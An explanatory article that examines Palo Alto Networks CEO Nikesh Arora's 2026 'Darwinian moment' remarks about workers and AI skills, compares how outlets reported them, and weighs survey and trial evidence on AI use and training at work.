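# Nikesh Arora's "Darwinian moment" warning to workers about AI

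## What Arora said and what the headlines added

Nikesh Arora is chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a Californian cybersecurity company. In June 2026, he said on the podcast 20VC that 90% of employees at big companies do not know how to use artificial intelligence (AI) well. He added that no school has a course for them, and that business is back to "a Darwinian moment" in which everybody must find out who is really good. Over the next two weeks, news outlets in the United States, India and Britain reported the interview, mostly as a warning to workers. Fortune magazine's headline ended "Evolve or get cut".

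Arora took over the company in 2018. Before that he was president and chief operating officer of SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and earlier he spent years at Google. 20VC's episode page, *Nikesh Arora on the Frontier Model Problem* (2026), puts the company's market value at $18 billion when he arrived and more than $225 billion by June 2026, with more than 21,000 employees. AI Magazine's *Palo Alto CEO Takes on AI* cites a quarterly filing showing that headcount rose by 5,423 between the end of financial year 2025 and the third quarter of financial year 2026. 许's article on the interview, *一线厂商：超过一半的企业现在用AI的方法是错的* (roughly, "more than half of companies now use AI the wrong way"), includes Arora's account of arriving in the United States with two suitcases and $200, then working as a security guard and flipping burgers to pay for his studies. That history may help explain why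 he expects people to teach themselves.

Palo Alto Networks also makes money when other companies adopt AI. It markets Prisma AIRS, a product for protecting its customers' AI systems. In *Securing AI Without Slowing Business* (2026), an episode of the company's podcast, Arora complained that security always becomes an afterthought in periods of innovation. Garfinkle's Fortune profile, *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* (2026), describes him as someone chief executives turn to for advice about AI and security. Later in 2026 he told CNBC that AI was forcing companies to overhaul about $1 trillion of ageing security infrastructure, according to OODA Loop's *Palo Alto CEO says $1 trillion of cybersecurity infrastructure isn't ready*. So many of the executives who hear from him that AI will sort their workforces are his customers or people he would like as customers, which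 is a reason to want evidence beyond his word. But he also runs a workforce of 21,000 and has presumably watched many of them try to use these tools.

Coverage of his remarks loosely uses several employment terms whose differences matter here. *Attrition* means employees leaving voluntarily or retiring, and companies report it as a share of staff per month or year. A *layoff*, called redundancy in Britain, ends jobs because the employer no longer wants the posts. A *dismissal* ends one person's employment because of conduct or performance, and the post may remain. *Retraining* means teaching existing employees new skills for their present job or another.

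*AI-savvy* is Arora's term for employees who can use AI well in their work, and he gives no test for it. The skills it requires have probably changed with the arrival of *AI agents*, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps instead of only answering questions. Arora's example on the podcast was Waymo's driverless car, which he called the biggest agent product in existence. Software decides when to turn and stop, as a human driver used to. An employee who works with agents has to hand over whole tasks and judge the results, which is a different skill from typing a good question.

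### His words in order

The remarks on workers fill only a small part of a long conversation. Harry Stebbings, who hosts 20VC, published a running order with the audio version that goes past 70 minutes. Most of the conversation is about the business of AI: what companies will pay for tokens (the units of text by which AI firms charge), which firms will make the profits, and whether governments should regulate the most advanced models. Three entries in the middle deal with how to run a company through the change. The first, at 37:10, is "Why Brian Armstrong's AI-First Playbook Doesn't Work Everywhere" (Armstrong is the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase). The second, at 40:00, covers the biggest mistake chief executives make with AI, and the third, at 42:00, covers how Arora creates "Darwinian competition" inside his company. A new topic starts at 43:00, so the passage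 that made the news most likely falls within those six minutes or so. 20VC (2026) posted the video version on 22 June with a separate list of chapters, and no chapter title mentions workers.

ITPro's *Give me three years, I’ll have hopefully enough AI savvy people* prints the longest unbroken quotation from Arora. He began by saying that 90% of "enterprise employees", meaning people who work for large organisations, "are not AI savvy". He said he cannot send them to university because no school offers the course, so they "have to be able to learn on their own". He then described "a Darwinian moment where everybody has to figure out who's really good".

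Read in that order, the sentence about Darwin comes across as a conclusion about employers. If no school teaches the skill, no diploma certifies it, and companies that want AI-savvy people must find another way to recognise them. AI Magazine took "everybody" to mean these companies. The word could also include workers, who are about to find out how they compare, but neither reading makes the sentence an instruction to evolve.

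Both ITPro and Fortune follow this with Arora's comments on companies that have made deep cuts. Arora said Armstrong and Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, had cut 30 or 40% of their staff because they had "figured out there is no redemption". *CEO of $248 billion cybersecurity company says workers are about to face* (Burleigh, 2026) includes two further sentences in which Arora speaks as if he were one of these executives: "I can't train these people", so he will find others who can come in and help. A reader who skims the quotation could easily mistake the executives' reasoning for Arora's own policy.

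His policy at Palo Alto Networks is slower. About 2% of staff leave each month, and the company replaces them with AI-savvy people it finds at hackathons, short contests to build working software. He said he would have "transformed" 20 to 25% of his team within 12 months and would "hopefully" have enough AI-savvy people within three years.

Arora used the word "Darwinian" a second time, in a gentler context. He described gathering 14 of his senior leaders and asking each what they had done with AI in the three days since they last spoke. He said that watching their peers show off good work makes them want to do the same, which creates "a little bit of Darwinian competition amongst them". He hopes the 14 will then do this with the people below them. The account ITPro quotes doesn't mention anyone losing a job. 20VC included this use of the word, but not the "Darwinian moment", in its list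 of topics for the episode.

### From the podcast to the headlines

Burleigh's article appeared in Fortune on 1 July, nine days after the podcast. Its quotations match ITPro's apart from an occasional word, but it reverses the order of the remarks. It opens with Burleigh's own sentence about workers who must evolve "or risk being left in the dust", then quotes the "Darwinian moment", and presents the lines about having to learn alone as something Arora "added". The new order turns a remark about how employers will recognise talent into a threat to workers. Arora's point about the lack of courses, which was his reason for the remark, becomes advice on how to survive that threat.

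In the headline Fortune put quotation marks around "Darwinian moment" and none around "Evolve or get cut". The second phrase does not occur among the words Burleigh quotes from him, and it is also missing from the quotations in ITPro and AI Magazine. That does not prove he never used it; only the recording of those few minutes could rule it out. But a reporter who had such a line on tape would hardly leave it out of an article whose headline depends on it, so the likeliest origin is an editor at Fortune summing up the piece. (The same headline values the company at $248 billion while the article beneath it has $278 billion, which suggests that nobody checked the one against the other very closely.)

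Two days later, the Indian outlet Pratahkal (2026) led its Hindi report on the same interview with a different warning, that half the jobs in marketing, human resources and finance could go. Arora had offered that figure as a rule of thumb for the next three years.

On 6 July, IBTimes UK published *Workers Face a 'Darwinian Moment'* (2026). Its full headline presents "Evolve or Get Cut" as a quotation from Arora, the "Billionaire Palo Alto CEO", with quotation marks around the phrase and the verb "says" before it. Fortune had printed the phrase five days earlier as its own gloss.

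The coverage also widened the group Arora was talking about. He spoke of enterprise employees. Burleigh's text stays close to that with "employees at big companies", but the caption under Fortune's photograph drops the qualification and says 90% of employees lack the skill, and ITPro introduces the remark as one about workers globally. A shop assistant or a nurse in a small practice who read the headlines would reasonably think Arora was judging them, though nothing in his quoted words supports that.

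### Retraining or replacement

The outlets also disagree about what Arora recommends. In a photo caption, IBTimes UK wrote that he urges companies to invest in retraining and warns them against replacing employees instead of developing them. The same article's summary says he puts skills ahead of layoffs. Fortune reports nearly the opposite, that he tells workers to learn by themselves while he restaffs the company from hackathons.

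Much of the conflict comes from mixing up two questions. The first is whether a company should lay people off because they lack AI skill. Arora differs from Armstrong and Dorsey on this, at least for his own company. He relies on attrition, and ITPro reports that the company uses no punitive measures to push staff towards AI. According to 20VC's title for that part of the talk, Armstrong's approach does not work everywhere. AI Magazine goes further and says that Arora criticises the two men, but the sentences it quotes only describe how they reasoned. The talk of "no redemption" is also rather close to Arora's own remark that he has nowhere to send people to learn.

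Arora's quoted words give IBTimes UK very little support on the other question, whether the company should teach the people it has. He says he cannot send employees to university, that the course does not exist, and that they must learn on their own. When he says he expects 20 to 25% of his team to be "transformed" in 12 months, he means replaced, since 2% of staff leaving each month comes to about 24% in a year. The best support for the retraining reading is the meeting of the 14 leaders, which aims to change how existing employees work and to spread that change down through the company. It is a real effort to get employees to learn, but it relies on ambition and rivalry, and he is not quoted as mentioning lessons or a training budget for it.

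The published quotations support Fortune's account over IBTimes UK's on who does the teaching, but they count against Fortune's headline on who gets cut. To "get cut" is to be laid off or dismissed, and Arora's plan for his own company, as quoted, calls for replacing workers without doing either. Under that plan, a Palo Alto Networks employee who never learns to use AI and never resigns does not lose the job.

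### Two meanings of "evolve"

The metaphor hides this difference. In biology, only populations evolve. A finch with a thin beak keeps it until it dies. But if finches with thick beaks leave more young in dry years, and the young inherit those beaks, the population's average beak grows thicker over the generations. A worker told to "evolve or get cut" is therefore told to do something that no individual does in Darwin's theory. In that theory, populations evolve because some members are cut and others take their place.

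A workforce can change in that way, and it can also change in a way that finches cannot, because people can learn a new skill in the middle of life. It helps to have a name for each. *Adaptation* here means that the members of a workforce learn; *selection* means that other people replace some of them. (Biologists use "adaptation" differently, for a trait that selection has produced.)

Suppose a company has 100 people, of whom 10 are AI-savvy, the proportion in Arora's figure. If 20 of the other 90 teach themselves, the company has 30 AI-savvy people. It also has 30 if 20 of the 90 leave and it hires 20 AI-savvy people to replace them. A chief executive who counts skilled staff sees the same result in both cases, but in the first the 20 people have a new skill and their old job, while in the second they are looking for work or have found it elsewhere. Arora's public remarks mix the two. "They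 have to learn" is about adaptation, hiring from hackathons is selection, and the "Darwinian moment" could be either, which is probably part of why reporters came away with such different stories.

Selection also has a limit that adaptation lacks, because replacing an unskilled employee with a skilled one does not increase the total number of skilled people. If only one employee in ten is AI-savvy, as Arora says, a single company with money and a good reputation can hire all its staff from that tenth, but large companies as a group cannot. Even if hiring works well at Palo Alto Networks, it cannot be the general remedy, and more people will have to learn to use AI.

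Another difference from nature is that a manager picks who survives in a company, whereas nobody picks the finches that survive a drought. This makes the process more like breeding dogs or pigeons, and breeders get whatever they select for, whether or not it is what they needed. In practice, "who's really good" then means who does well on the test the employer happens to use.

### The argument in four steps

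With the headlines set aside, the warning comes down to an argument that can be checked piece by piece:

1. Most employees lack the skill to use AI well.
2. Courses cannot give it to them, so they must teach themselves.
3. Firms will replace those who do not.
4. So learning AI decides who keeps a job.

Arora said outright that most employees lack the skill and gave a number, but neither ITPro nor Fortune reports a survey or a definition behind it. He did not blame only workers. According to 许, he said that more than half of companies still use AI wrongly, fitting it into existing routines, for example to scan invoices 20% faster, when they should be redesigning the work around it. A clerk cannot redesign a finance department, so some employees who seem to lack skill may instead lack the opportunity to use AI well.

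The claim about courses is also his, and it is a little surprising from the head of a company that sells classroom training and certificates in its own field. Even if no school teaches the skill, people need not learn it alone, because they can learn from colleagues, during working hours, on tasks their employer has chosen for the purpose. Arora's sessions with his 14 leaders are something like this. He also told 20VC that he needs to transform the company "from the top down, not from the bottom up", which is hard to reconcile with leaving each employee to learn unaided.

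Arora's evidence that firms will replace those who do not learn is two companies that made deep cuts and his own plan, which fits the claim badly. He plans to rely on attrition, so the people who leave will be those who choose to. Some of them will be AI-savvy and may leave because other employers want them, while colleagues who have learned nothing stay. His claim assumes that companies will identify and remove the people who have not learned. Some may do so, but by his own account Palo Alto Networks is waiting for people to leave.

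None of the three outlets quotes Arora as saying that learning AI decides who keeps a job. In Fortune, that conclusion comes from Burleigh, who writes that the lack of skill could determine the fate of people's careers, and from another chief executive she quotes, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang thinks that most people who lose a job will lose it to somebody who uses AI, not to AI itself. She also quotes Sundar Pichai of Google, who makes a more modest claim, that people who learn to use AI "will do better". Someone can do better than their colleagues and still lose their job if the employer abolishes the post.

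The argument is weakest here because it assumes that the jobs will still exist for people who learn to use AI. Arora gave a reason to doubt this in the same interview, when he forecast that departments would shrink to half their size. He said he has 600 people in marketing. If 400 of them taught themselves to use AI and the department shrank to 300, at least 100 of them would have no place in it despite following the advice in the headlines.

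## What "AI-savvy" means and how many workers are

Arora cites no source for his 90% figure in the published quotations. He may have based it on what he sees in his own company and his customers' companies, or he may have meant it loosely, as "nearly everybody". Surveys can still test the figure, but only if "AI-savvy" is defined. The share of workers who qualify ranges from perhaps three quarters to one in twenty, depending on what the definition requires them to do.

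A large company may buy an AI licence for a clerk who handles suppliers' invoices, but that only gives her access. She may use the system now and then, perhaps to reword an awkward email, or every day. Her work may become better or faster, though daily use does not guarantee that. Or she may change the process so that software reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it, and she looks only at the ones that fail to match. To do that, she has to understand the company's accounts, know where AI makes mistakes and have a boss who lets her try.

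Arora probably meant something close to that last accomplishment. He complained that companies patch AI onto old routines. According to 许, he wants them to let AI do 80% of the thinking and judging. In hiring, for example, AI would screen applications and write interview questions for each candidate. AI Magazine quotes him as saying that many of his own staff want "more technical resources, more AI-savvy resources" for projects in marketing and human resources. In that sentence, an AI-savvy person is someone a department asks for when it wants something built. His hiring from hackathons also suggests that he means people who can build things. These remarks don't define the term, but he probably wouldn't be satisfied with someone who only uses a chatbot to polish emails.

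### Surveys of AI use at work

The most useful surveys are American, and their results differ widely because they ask different groups different questions. Access is the hardest to measure. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that about 18% had as of April 2026. Their more detailed questions, which ran from November to February, drew about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%.

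That 18% is a poor measure of how many workers have access to AI, because most firms are small. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ only 27% of the workforce. To measure access, Allen prefers a November 2025 survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Weighted by headcount, the survey found that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. Allen calls this an upper bound on access, since it counts a firm's whole staff even if only one department uses AI.

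Firm size doesn't fully explain the gap, though. When the Census results are also weighted by employment, they rise only to 32%, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions and who answers them. Allen suggests that businesses may think the Census question is about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

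The polling company Gallup has the most regular series on individuals' use of AI. It draws a random sample of employed adults from its panel and asks how often they use AI in their role, with answers from "daily" to "never". Kemp (2026) reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that the February 2026 round reached 23,717 people. The latest results, from August, are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

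The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, asks a simpler question. Each quarter, it reaches about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 through a commercial online panel and asks those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Generative AI produces text, images or code, as chatbots do.) The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45% of workers said yes by May 2026.

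The Census Bureau also surveys households, and in March 2026 it asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks, such as writing, searching for information or coding. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% had. This figure is unsurprisingly higher than the 45%, since a list of tasks helps people remember using AI and the question gave voice recognition as an example of AI.

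None of these surveys includes a check of workers' output to see whether AI has improved it. The closest substitute is in the Census household survey, where people who had used AI at work in the past week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. Of these, 30% said three hours or more, 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer.

The best-known figure on redesign comes from an Ipsos poll for Google of 4,464 employed adults in December 2025. It classed 5% of workers as "AI fluent", meaning they had redesigned or reorganised significant portions of their work with AI (Fortune, 2026). Google sells AI to businesses and has an interest in saying that most staff have far to go, but a Gallup survey from May 2026 gives the low figure some support. Among employees of organisations that had adopted AI, 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed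 how work gets done there. A little under half of all employees said they worked in such organisations, so that is about 7% of the workforce.

The table lists these measures from easiest to hardest to satisfy. Three of its figures are approximate, each calculated by multiplying one published share by another.

| Meaning of "AI-savvy" | Measure | Workers who qualify | Workers who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
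| Has access | Employer has adopted AI (Allen, November 2025) | 78% at most | 22% at least |
| Has access | Says employer has integrated AI (Gallup, August 2026) | 49% | 51%, including the unsure |
| Uses it at all | At least a few times a year (Gallup, August 2026) | 53% | 47% |
| Uses it at all | Uses generative AI for the job (St. Louis Fed, May 2026) | 45% | 55% |
| Uses it daily | Gallup, August 2026 | 16% | 84% |
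| Uses it daily | Every day in the past week (U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026) | about 13% | about 87% |
| Gets more done | Saved three hours or more (U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026) | about 12% | about 88% |
| Redesigns work | Strongly agrees AI has transformed the organisation's work (Gallup, May 2026) | about 7% | about 93% |
| Redesigns work | "AI fluent" (Google and Ipsos, in Fortune) | 5% | 95% |

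Arora's 90% figure is far too high if "AI-savvy" means using AI at all. It is accurate to within a few percentage points if the term means using AI daily, measured across the whole workforce, and slightly too low if it means redesigning work.

Arora was talking about employees of large organisations, but the table covers workers of all kinds. Daily AI use is much more common in the kind of company he runs. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services use AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. If "AI-savvy" means using AI daily, a claim that 90% of a technology company's employees are not AI-savvy would be badly wrong. It could be plausible only under a stricter definition.

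KPMG, the accounting and consulting company, ran such a test with the University of Texas at Austin, studying how 2,500 of its employees used AI over eight months. Nearly 90% of them used it, but only about 5% did so in a highly sophisticated way, according to *Generative AI and Accounting*, from the university's McCombs School of Business. These employees had access to AI and plenty of practice, yet about 95% still fell short of that standard. If Arora had this kind of skill in mind, his figure is reasonable and perhaps generous.

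### Shallow use and its causes

Even people who use AI do little of their work with it. In September 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,010 workers "how much of your work is done with AI?" Lin, of Pew, reports that only 2% answered all or most of it and 19% some of it. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2% of them, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

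*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) breaks these averages down by occupation and task, using nearly 14,000 responses to the Real-Time Population Survey. Each person saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and was asked which they performed and which AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and most were far below that. People who do nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it, which fits Arora's belief that there is something about the person to discover.

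Some workers don't use AI for reasons other than a lack of skill. The St. Louis Fed reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at work, although one common measure of AI exposure (how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up) predicts 61%. Privacy rules may well keep them from pasting patients' records into a chatbot. Licensed practical nurses use AI even less, at 10.4%, because a lot of nursing happens at a bedside. The same survey found that 62% of adults use generative AI at work or outside it, so some people who count as non-users at work have presumably learned the basics at home.

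The most demanding meaning of "AI-savvy", redesigning a process, depends even more on employers. Bonney and colleagues found that among American businesses that use AI, 57% use it in only one to three business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace or create tasks. Only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Arora's 90% figure is therefore most accurate under this definition, but it also reveals the least about individual workers, because few of them have the authority to redesign a process.

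The number will also become outdated quickly if it refers to daily use. Gallup's figure for daily use was 8% in mid-2025, as Allen notes, and 16% in August 2026. The share of employees at AI-adopting organisations who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done has risen much less, from about one in ten in February 2026 to 14% in May.

### Ways of measuring skill

Almost everything in the table is self-reported. Such data is easy to collect and covers people who never use AI, but people describe their habits and opinions imperfectly. Some have also had reasons to distort their answers. Allen suggests that employees may have kept quiet about using AI in the early days, when companies worried about security, whereas managers are now under pressure to report more use.

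People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is not a guide to their effect in 2026. The misjudgement is more worrying, because the developers knew their trade thoroughly and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup. It should lower confidence in people's estimates of the hours AI saves them, including those in the Census survey.

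Trials like METR's come closest to a proper test of skill. An employer could give people the same realistic task and the same AI tools, then have somebody mark the results without knowing who produced them. This takes time, needs a different task for each kind of job, and has to be repeated as the tools change. A hackathon is a rough version of this test for people who write software, but a company would learn little from one about a payroll manager's skill with AI.

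Usage logs don't rely on workers' memory, because they record every message sent to a company's AI system. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied logs from the business version of ChatGPT, including more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the other two were its paid contractors. They found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior colleagues, and that marketing and communications staff send more than executives. A company that ranked its workers by message count would therefore tend to rate junior staff as the most AI-savvy. That ranking might be right, but it would put a senior lawyer who asks one well-prepared question a day near the bottom.

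Logs also leave out important context. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found poor agreement among the four sources on which tasks people use AI for. Every pairwise correlation was below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They think much of the problem is that the software used to classify the chats usually lacks the user's occupation. It classified more than 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Without the occupation, a lawyer drafting a contract and a scientist writing up results both look like people editing text. An AI system's logs also cover only the people who use it, so they can't show how many workers lack the skill.

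Token counts are an even cruder measure of skill, though tempting to use because employers already have them on their bills. Chatterji and colleagues found that the tokens ChatGPT produced for its business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by the start of that period. That growth doesn't mean those firms' employees became four times as skilled. A clumsy user can easily use more tokens than a good one, because tokens add up when an employee asks for a long report instead of a short one, or needs six attempts to get an answer that a clearer request would have produced at once.

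The KPMG study tried to infer skill from the logs by grading the conversations. The researchers had an older OpenAI model, o1, assess each one, and extracted more than 50 variables from the results, according to Digital Today. They had 1.4 million prompts, or about 70 per employee per month, which is roughly three per working day. The sophisticated 5% held long conversations in which they kept refining the request. They also used AI across their work, gave it problems to solve and directed how it approached a task, as Reworked reports.

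This is a better measure than a count and the best evidence here for Arora's premise, but it has weaknesses. The employees all worked in KPMG's back office, and the company says it is using the findings in its work for clients, so it has an interest in the result. A model scored how the employees conversed with AI, which is only indirect evidence of the quality of the accounts or reports they produced. And someone who has built an automatic process that needs no conversation, which seems to be what Arora wants most, might not score well.

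### When employers count AI use

Some employers have made AI use part of how they judge staff. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, because he thought many people give up when their first request produces a poor answer and that comments from colleagues would help them improve. ITPro mentions reports that Block introduced AI mandates for its workers, and Coinbase fired people who refused to use the AI tools it had paid for.

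An employer that has bought thousands of AI licences wants them used, and counting use is the easiest way to check. According to the McCombs School of Business, most companies default to measuring activity, such as how often people use AI or how many prompts they write, rather than how well they use it or what results. KPMG also measured volume at first, but later decided that this wasn't enough.

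A usage count can be useful as long as nothing depends on it. If a department with 200 licences sends almost no messages, somebody should ask why. Once the count affects reviews or leaderboard places, employees have a reason to raise it for its own sake. They can ask for long answers that nobody will read, paste in whole manuals with a simple question, or leave an agent running on a pointless task overnight. All of these raise the count, and the employer pays for the tokens. Technology workers call this "tokenmaxxing". Burleigh uses the word (misspelt) for ambitious colleagues who are going "full steam ahead", and says other workers should be wary of them. The term refers only to how much AI these colleagues consume, so it doesn't indicate whether their work is any good.

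Rewarding use might still make sense if heavier users reliably did better work, and surveys suggest that they at least believe they do. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that 45% of employees who use AI for one or two purposes say it has improved their productivity. The share rises steadily with the number of purposes and reaches 90% among those with seven or more. Kemp notes that this doesn't prove adding uses causes the gain, because people who find AI valuable will look for more uses and some jobs offer more of them than others. The result also concerns variety, which a token count doesn't capture, since someone who generates the same kind of report all day can use many tokens for one purpose.

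Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a survey of 1,106 employed adults in July. Workers said they saved time in 37% of cases where AI helped with part of a task, and in 53% where it did most or all of the task. But about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, however much of the work AI did. Workers used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, but it is hard to judge their skill from that. Some had presumably asked so well that little needed fixing, while others may not have checked.

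The KPMG data are more direct evidence against rewarding volume. According to KPMG, frequency of use alone did not predict impact, and Reworked adds that the most successful users were not the ones who used AI the most or had the best technical skills. KPMG studied only its own staff and used an AI model as the judge, but the finding doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Kemp also cites studies from the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which chief executives reported that AI had had minimal effect on their companies' productivity over the previous three years. AI tools were much weaker for much of that period, so the effect may be larger now.

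An employer that rewards the volume of AI use therefore risks selecting for the wrong thing. Arora's sessions with his 14 senior leaders are better, because misleading well-informed rivals is harder than inflating a usage count. But a demonstration every few days favours projects that are quick to build and look clever over slower, plainer work such as replacing a company's invoice process.

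## Whether workers can be taught or must teach themselves

A company whose employees can't use AI well can teach them, wait for them to learn on their own, or find other people. Arora dismissed teaching, arguing that no school offers a course in using AI, so workers must learn by themselves.

Arora could mean that no suitable course exists, that a course wouldn't work even if one existed, or that people learn well enough without one. Any of these could be true without the others. The third matters most to workers, because advice to "learn on your own" only helps people who can.

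### The case for learning alone

Arora has two good reasons for his view. First, AI tools change within months. A teacher who wrote a course in mid-2025 on wording questions for a chatbot would have had to rewrite much of it a year later to cover agents. Second, universities often need more than a year just to approve a new degree, and students then take years to finish it.

Much of the skill is also knowing one's own job. A lecturer can explain how to instruct an agent, but doesn't know which of a company's suppliers regularly send invoices with the wrong total, or which manager has to approve an exception. The clerk who handles the invoices knows both, and she has to work out, alone or with colleagues, which parts of the process to hand over to the agent.

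Research on firms supports this second reason. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) traced firms' productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that employees acquire by doing the work. Kim, Kim and Koning ran a field experiment with 515 startups. Access to AI tools was not enough, and the firms gained when their teams learned where to reorganise work around AI, according to Buteau's summary, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

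Both reasons count against universities much more than against teaching in general, because an employer can run a course that uses current tools and the company's own invoices.

### The courses on offer

Taken literally, the claim that no course exists is false. In *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*, published on 10 June 2026, twelve days before 20VC posted its video of the interview, the British government listed several it had recently launched. They include an apprenticeship for AI and automation practitioners, shorter apprenticeship units in AI leadership, and free short courses for every adult in the country. The government wants to give 10 million workers AI skills, according to Learning News's *Government turns to skills to tackle low AI adoption among SMEs*.

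Some large employers run their own courses, which vary widely. Jones (2026) reports in *Behind Microsoft's efforts to push AI adoption* that the bank Citi requires the 180,000 employees with access to its AI tools to complete a 30-minute module on writing prompts. Microsoft's course takes three weeks. In June 2025 about 70 people from its engineering teams stopped normal work for a week to discuss how an "AI-first" team should operate. They then spent two weeks working at a deliberately slower pace while they practised, learned to build agents and took part in a hackathon. In January 2026 Microsoft began extending the course to its human resources staff, and it plans to offer the course companywide.

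Whether any of these is suitable depends on what the employer wants. Half an hour on prompts won't teach someone to rebuild a finance department's processes, which is closer to what Arora seems to mean by AI-savvy, but Microsoft's three weeks of training might. In a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 38% of employed people said that training in AI was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026). A worker who concludes that no course exists may work for an employer that doesn't offer one.

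### Trials of short courses

The clearest evidence that teaching works comes from *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026), which gave 164 law students an exam that required them to spot the legal issues in a case. The experiment randomly assigned each student to work without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with that access plus only about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with the same access, about a third of a letter grade. Students with access but no training did no better than those without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

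This is one small trial with students, and a gap that large would turn up about three times in a hundred even if training had no effect. Chen and Bao also suspect the training worked mainly by getting more students to use AI and did less for those who would have used it anyway, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle this. If they are right, ten minutes of instruction can get a hesitant employee started but may not make a regular user much better.

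Longer courses seem to change habits at work too. The British research company Public First tested courses of 2.5 to 5 hours for Google, with teachers, small businesses and trade union members. About 1,700 people took part, according to Computer Weekly. Public First's *AI Works* (2025) reports that the share of women using AI daily rose from 18% before the course to 45% three months after it, and the share of people over 55 from 13% to 35%. By then, 70% of participants had found uses for AI that the course hadn't covered, so it seems to have started them teaching themselves.

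The pilots had no comparison group, so some of these people might have taken up AI anyway. Those who kept using it may also have been more willing to answer the later survey, and Google has an interest in the results because it sells AI. But the general growth of AI use can't explain much of the change. Daily use more than doubled in three months among women in the pilots, while it took about a year to double in Gallup's American surveys.

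A poorly designed course can make people's work worse. Farach, Cambon and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, ran a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant (*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). They asked pairs of employees to write an AI plan for their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to talk the plan through on a video call and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this procedure produced fewer and worse documents.

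Each employee then received one of two kinds of training and wrote a second document alone. Some learned Copilot's features, and the others learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and go back and forth with it. The best documents from the thought-partner group were better than the best from the features group.

Neither result is very solid. All the pairs with the strict procedure attended in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, and 77 people in the afternoon group couldn't connect with their partners at all. An older OpenAI model graded the documents, and their length affected its grades. The second task also had no untrained group, so for that task the experiment can only compare one kind of training with another. Still, the failed video calls are a useful warning, because a company's training day can go wrong in the same way.

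A much larger trial should give better evidence on how to get reluctant employees to start using AI. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks to receive AI training, emails that encourage AI use, both or neither. The investigators include staff of OpenAI and the Spanish bank BBVA, and they planned to finish at the end of October 2026. Their main measure is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, which is a fair test of whether people start using AI but a poor test of whether they use it well.

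Courses can therefore work for beginners. None of these researchers followed employees for long enough, or asked enough of them, to find out whether a course can also teach the more ambitious skill of redesigning a process.

### Who learns without help

Most people who have learned to use AI at work probably had little teaching. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026), an article for the government agency Skills England, says that people in many British organisations learn informally and by trial and error. The results are very uneven. In the New York Fed's survey, the widest gaps are between workers with different levels of education and pay. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) shows that gaps also follow rank. Makridis, an economist who works with Gallup, analysed its surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026.

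| Workers compared | Share using AI at work | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates and non-graduates | 58.7% and 22.9% | Any use in the past year (Liberty Street Economics) |
| Earning over $200,000 and under $50,000 | 66.3% and 15.9% | Any use in the past year (Liberty Street Economics) |
| Full-time and part-time | 42.7% and 24.7% | Any use in the past year (Liberty Street Economics) |
| Senior leaders and staff who manage nobody | Low 40s and low 20s | Frequent use (Makridis) |

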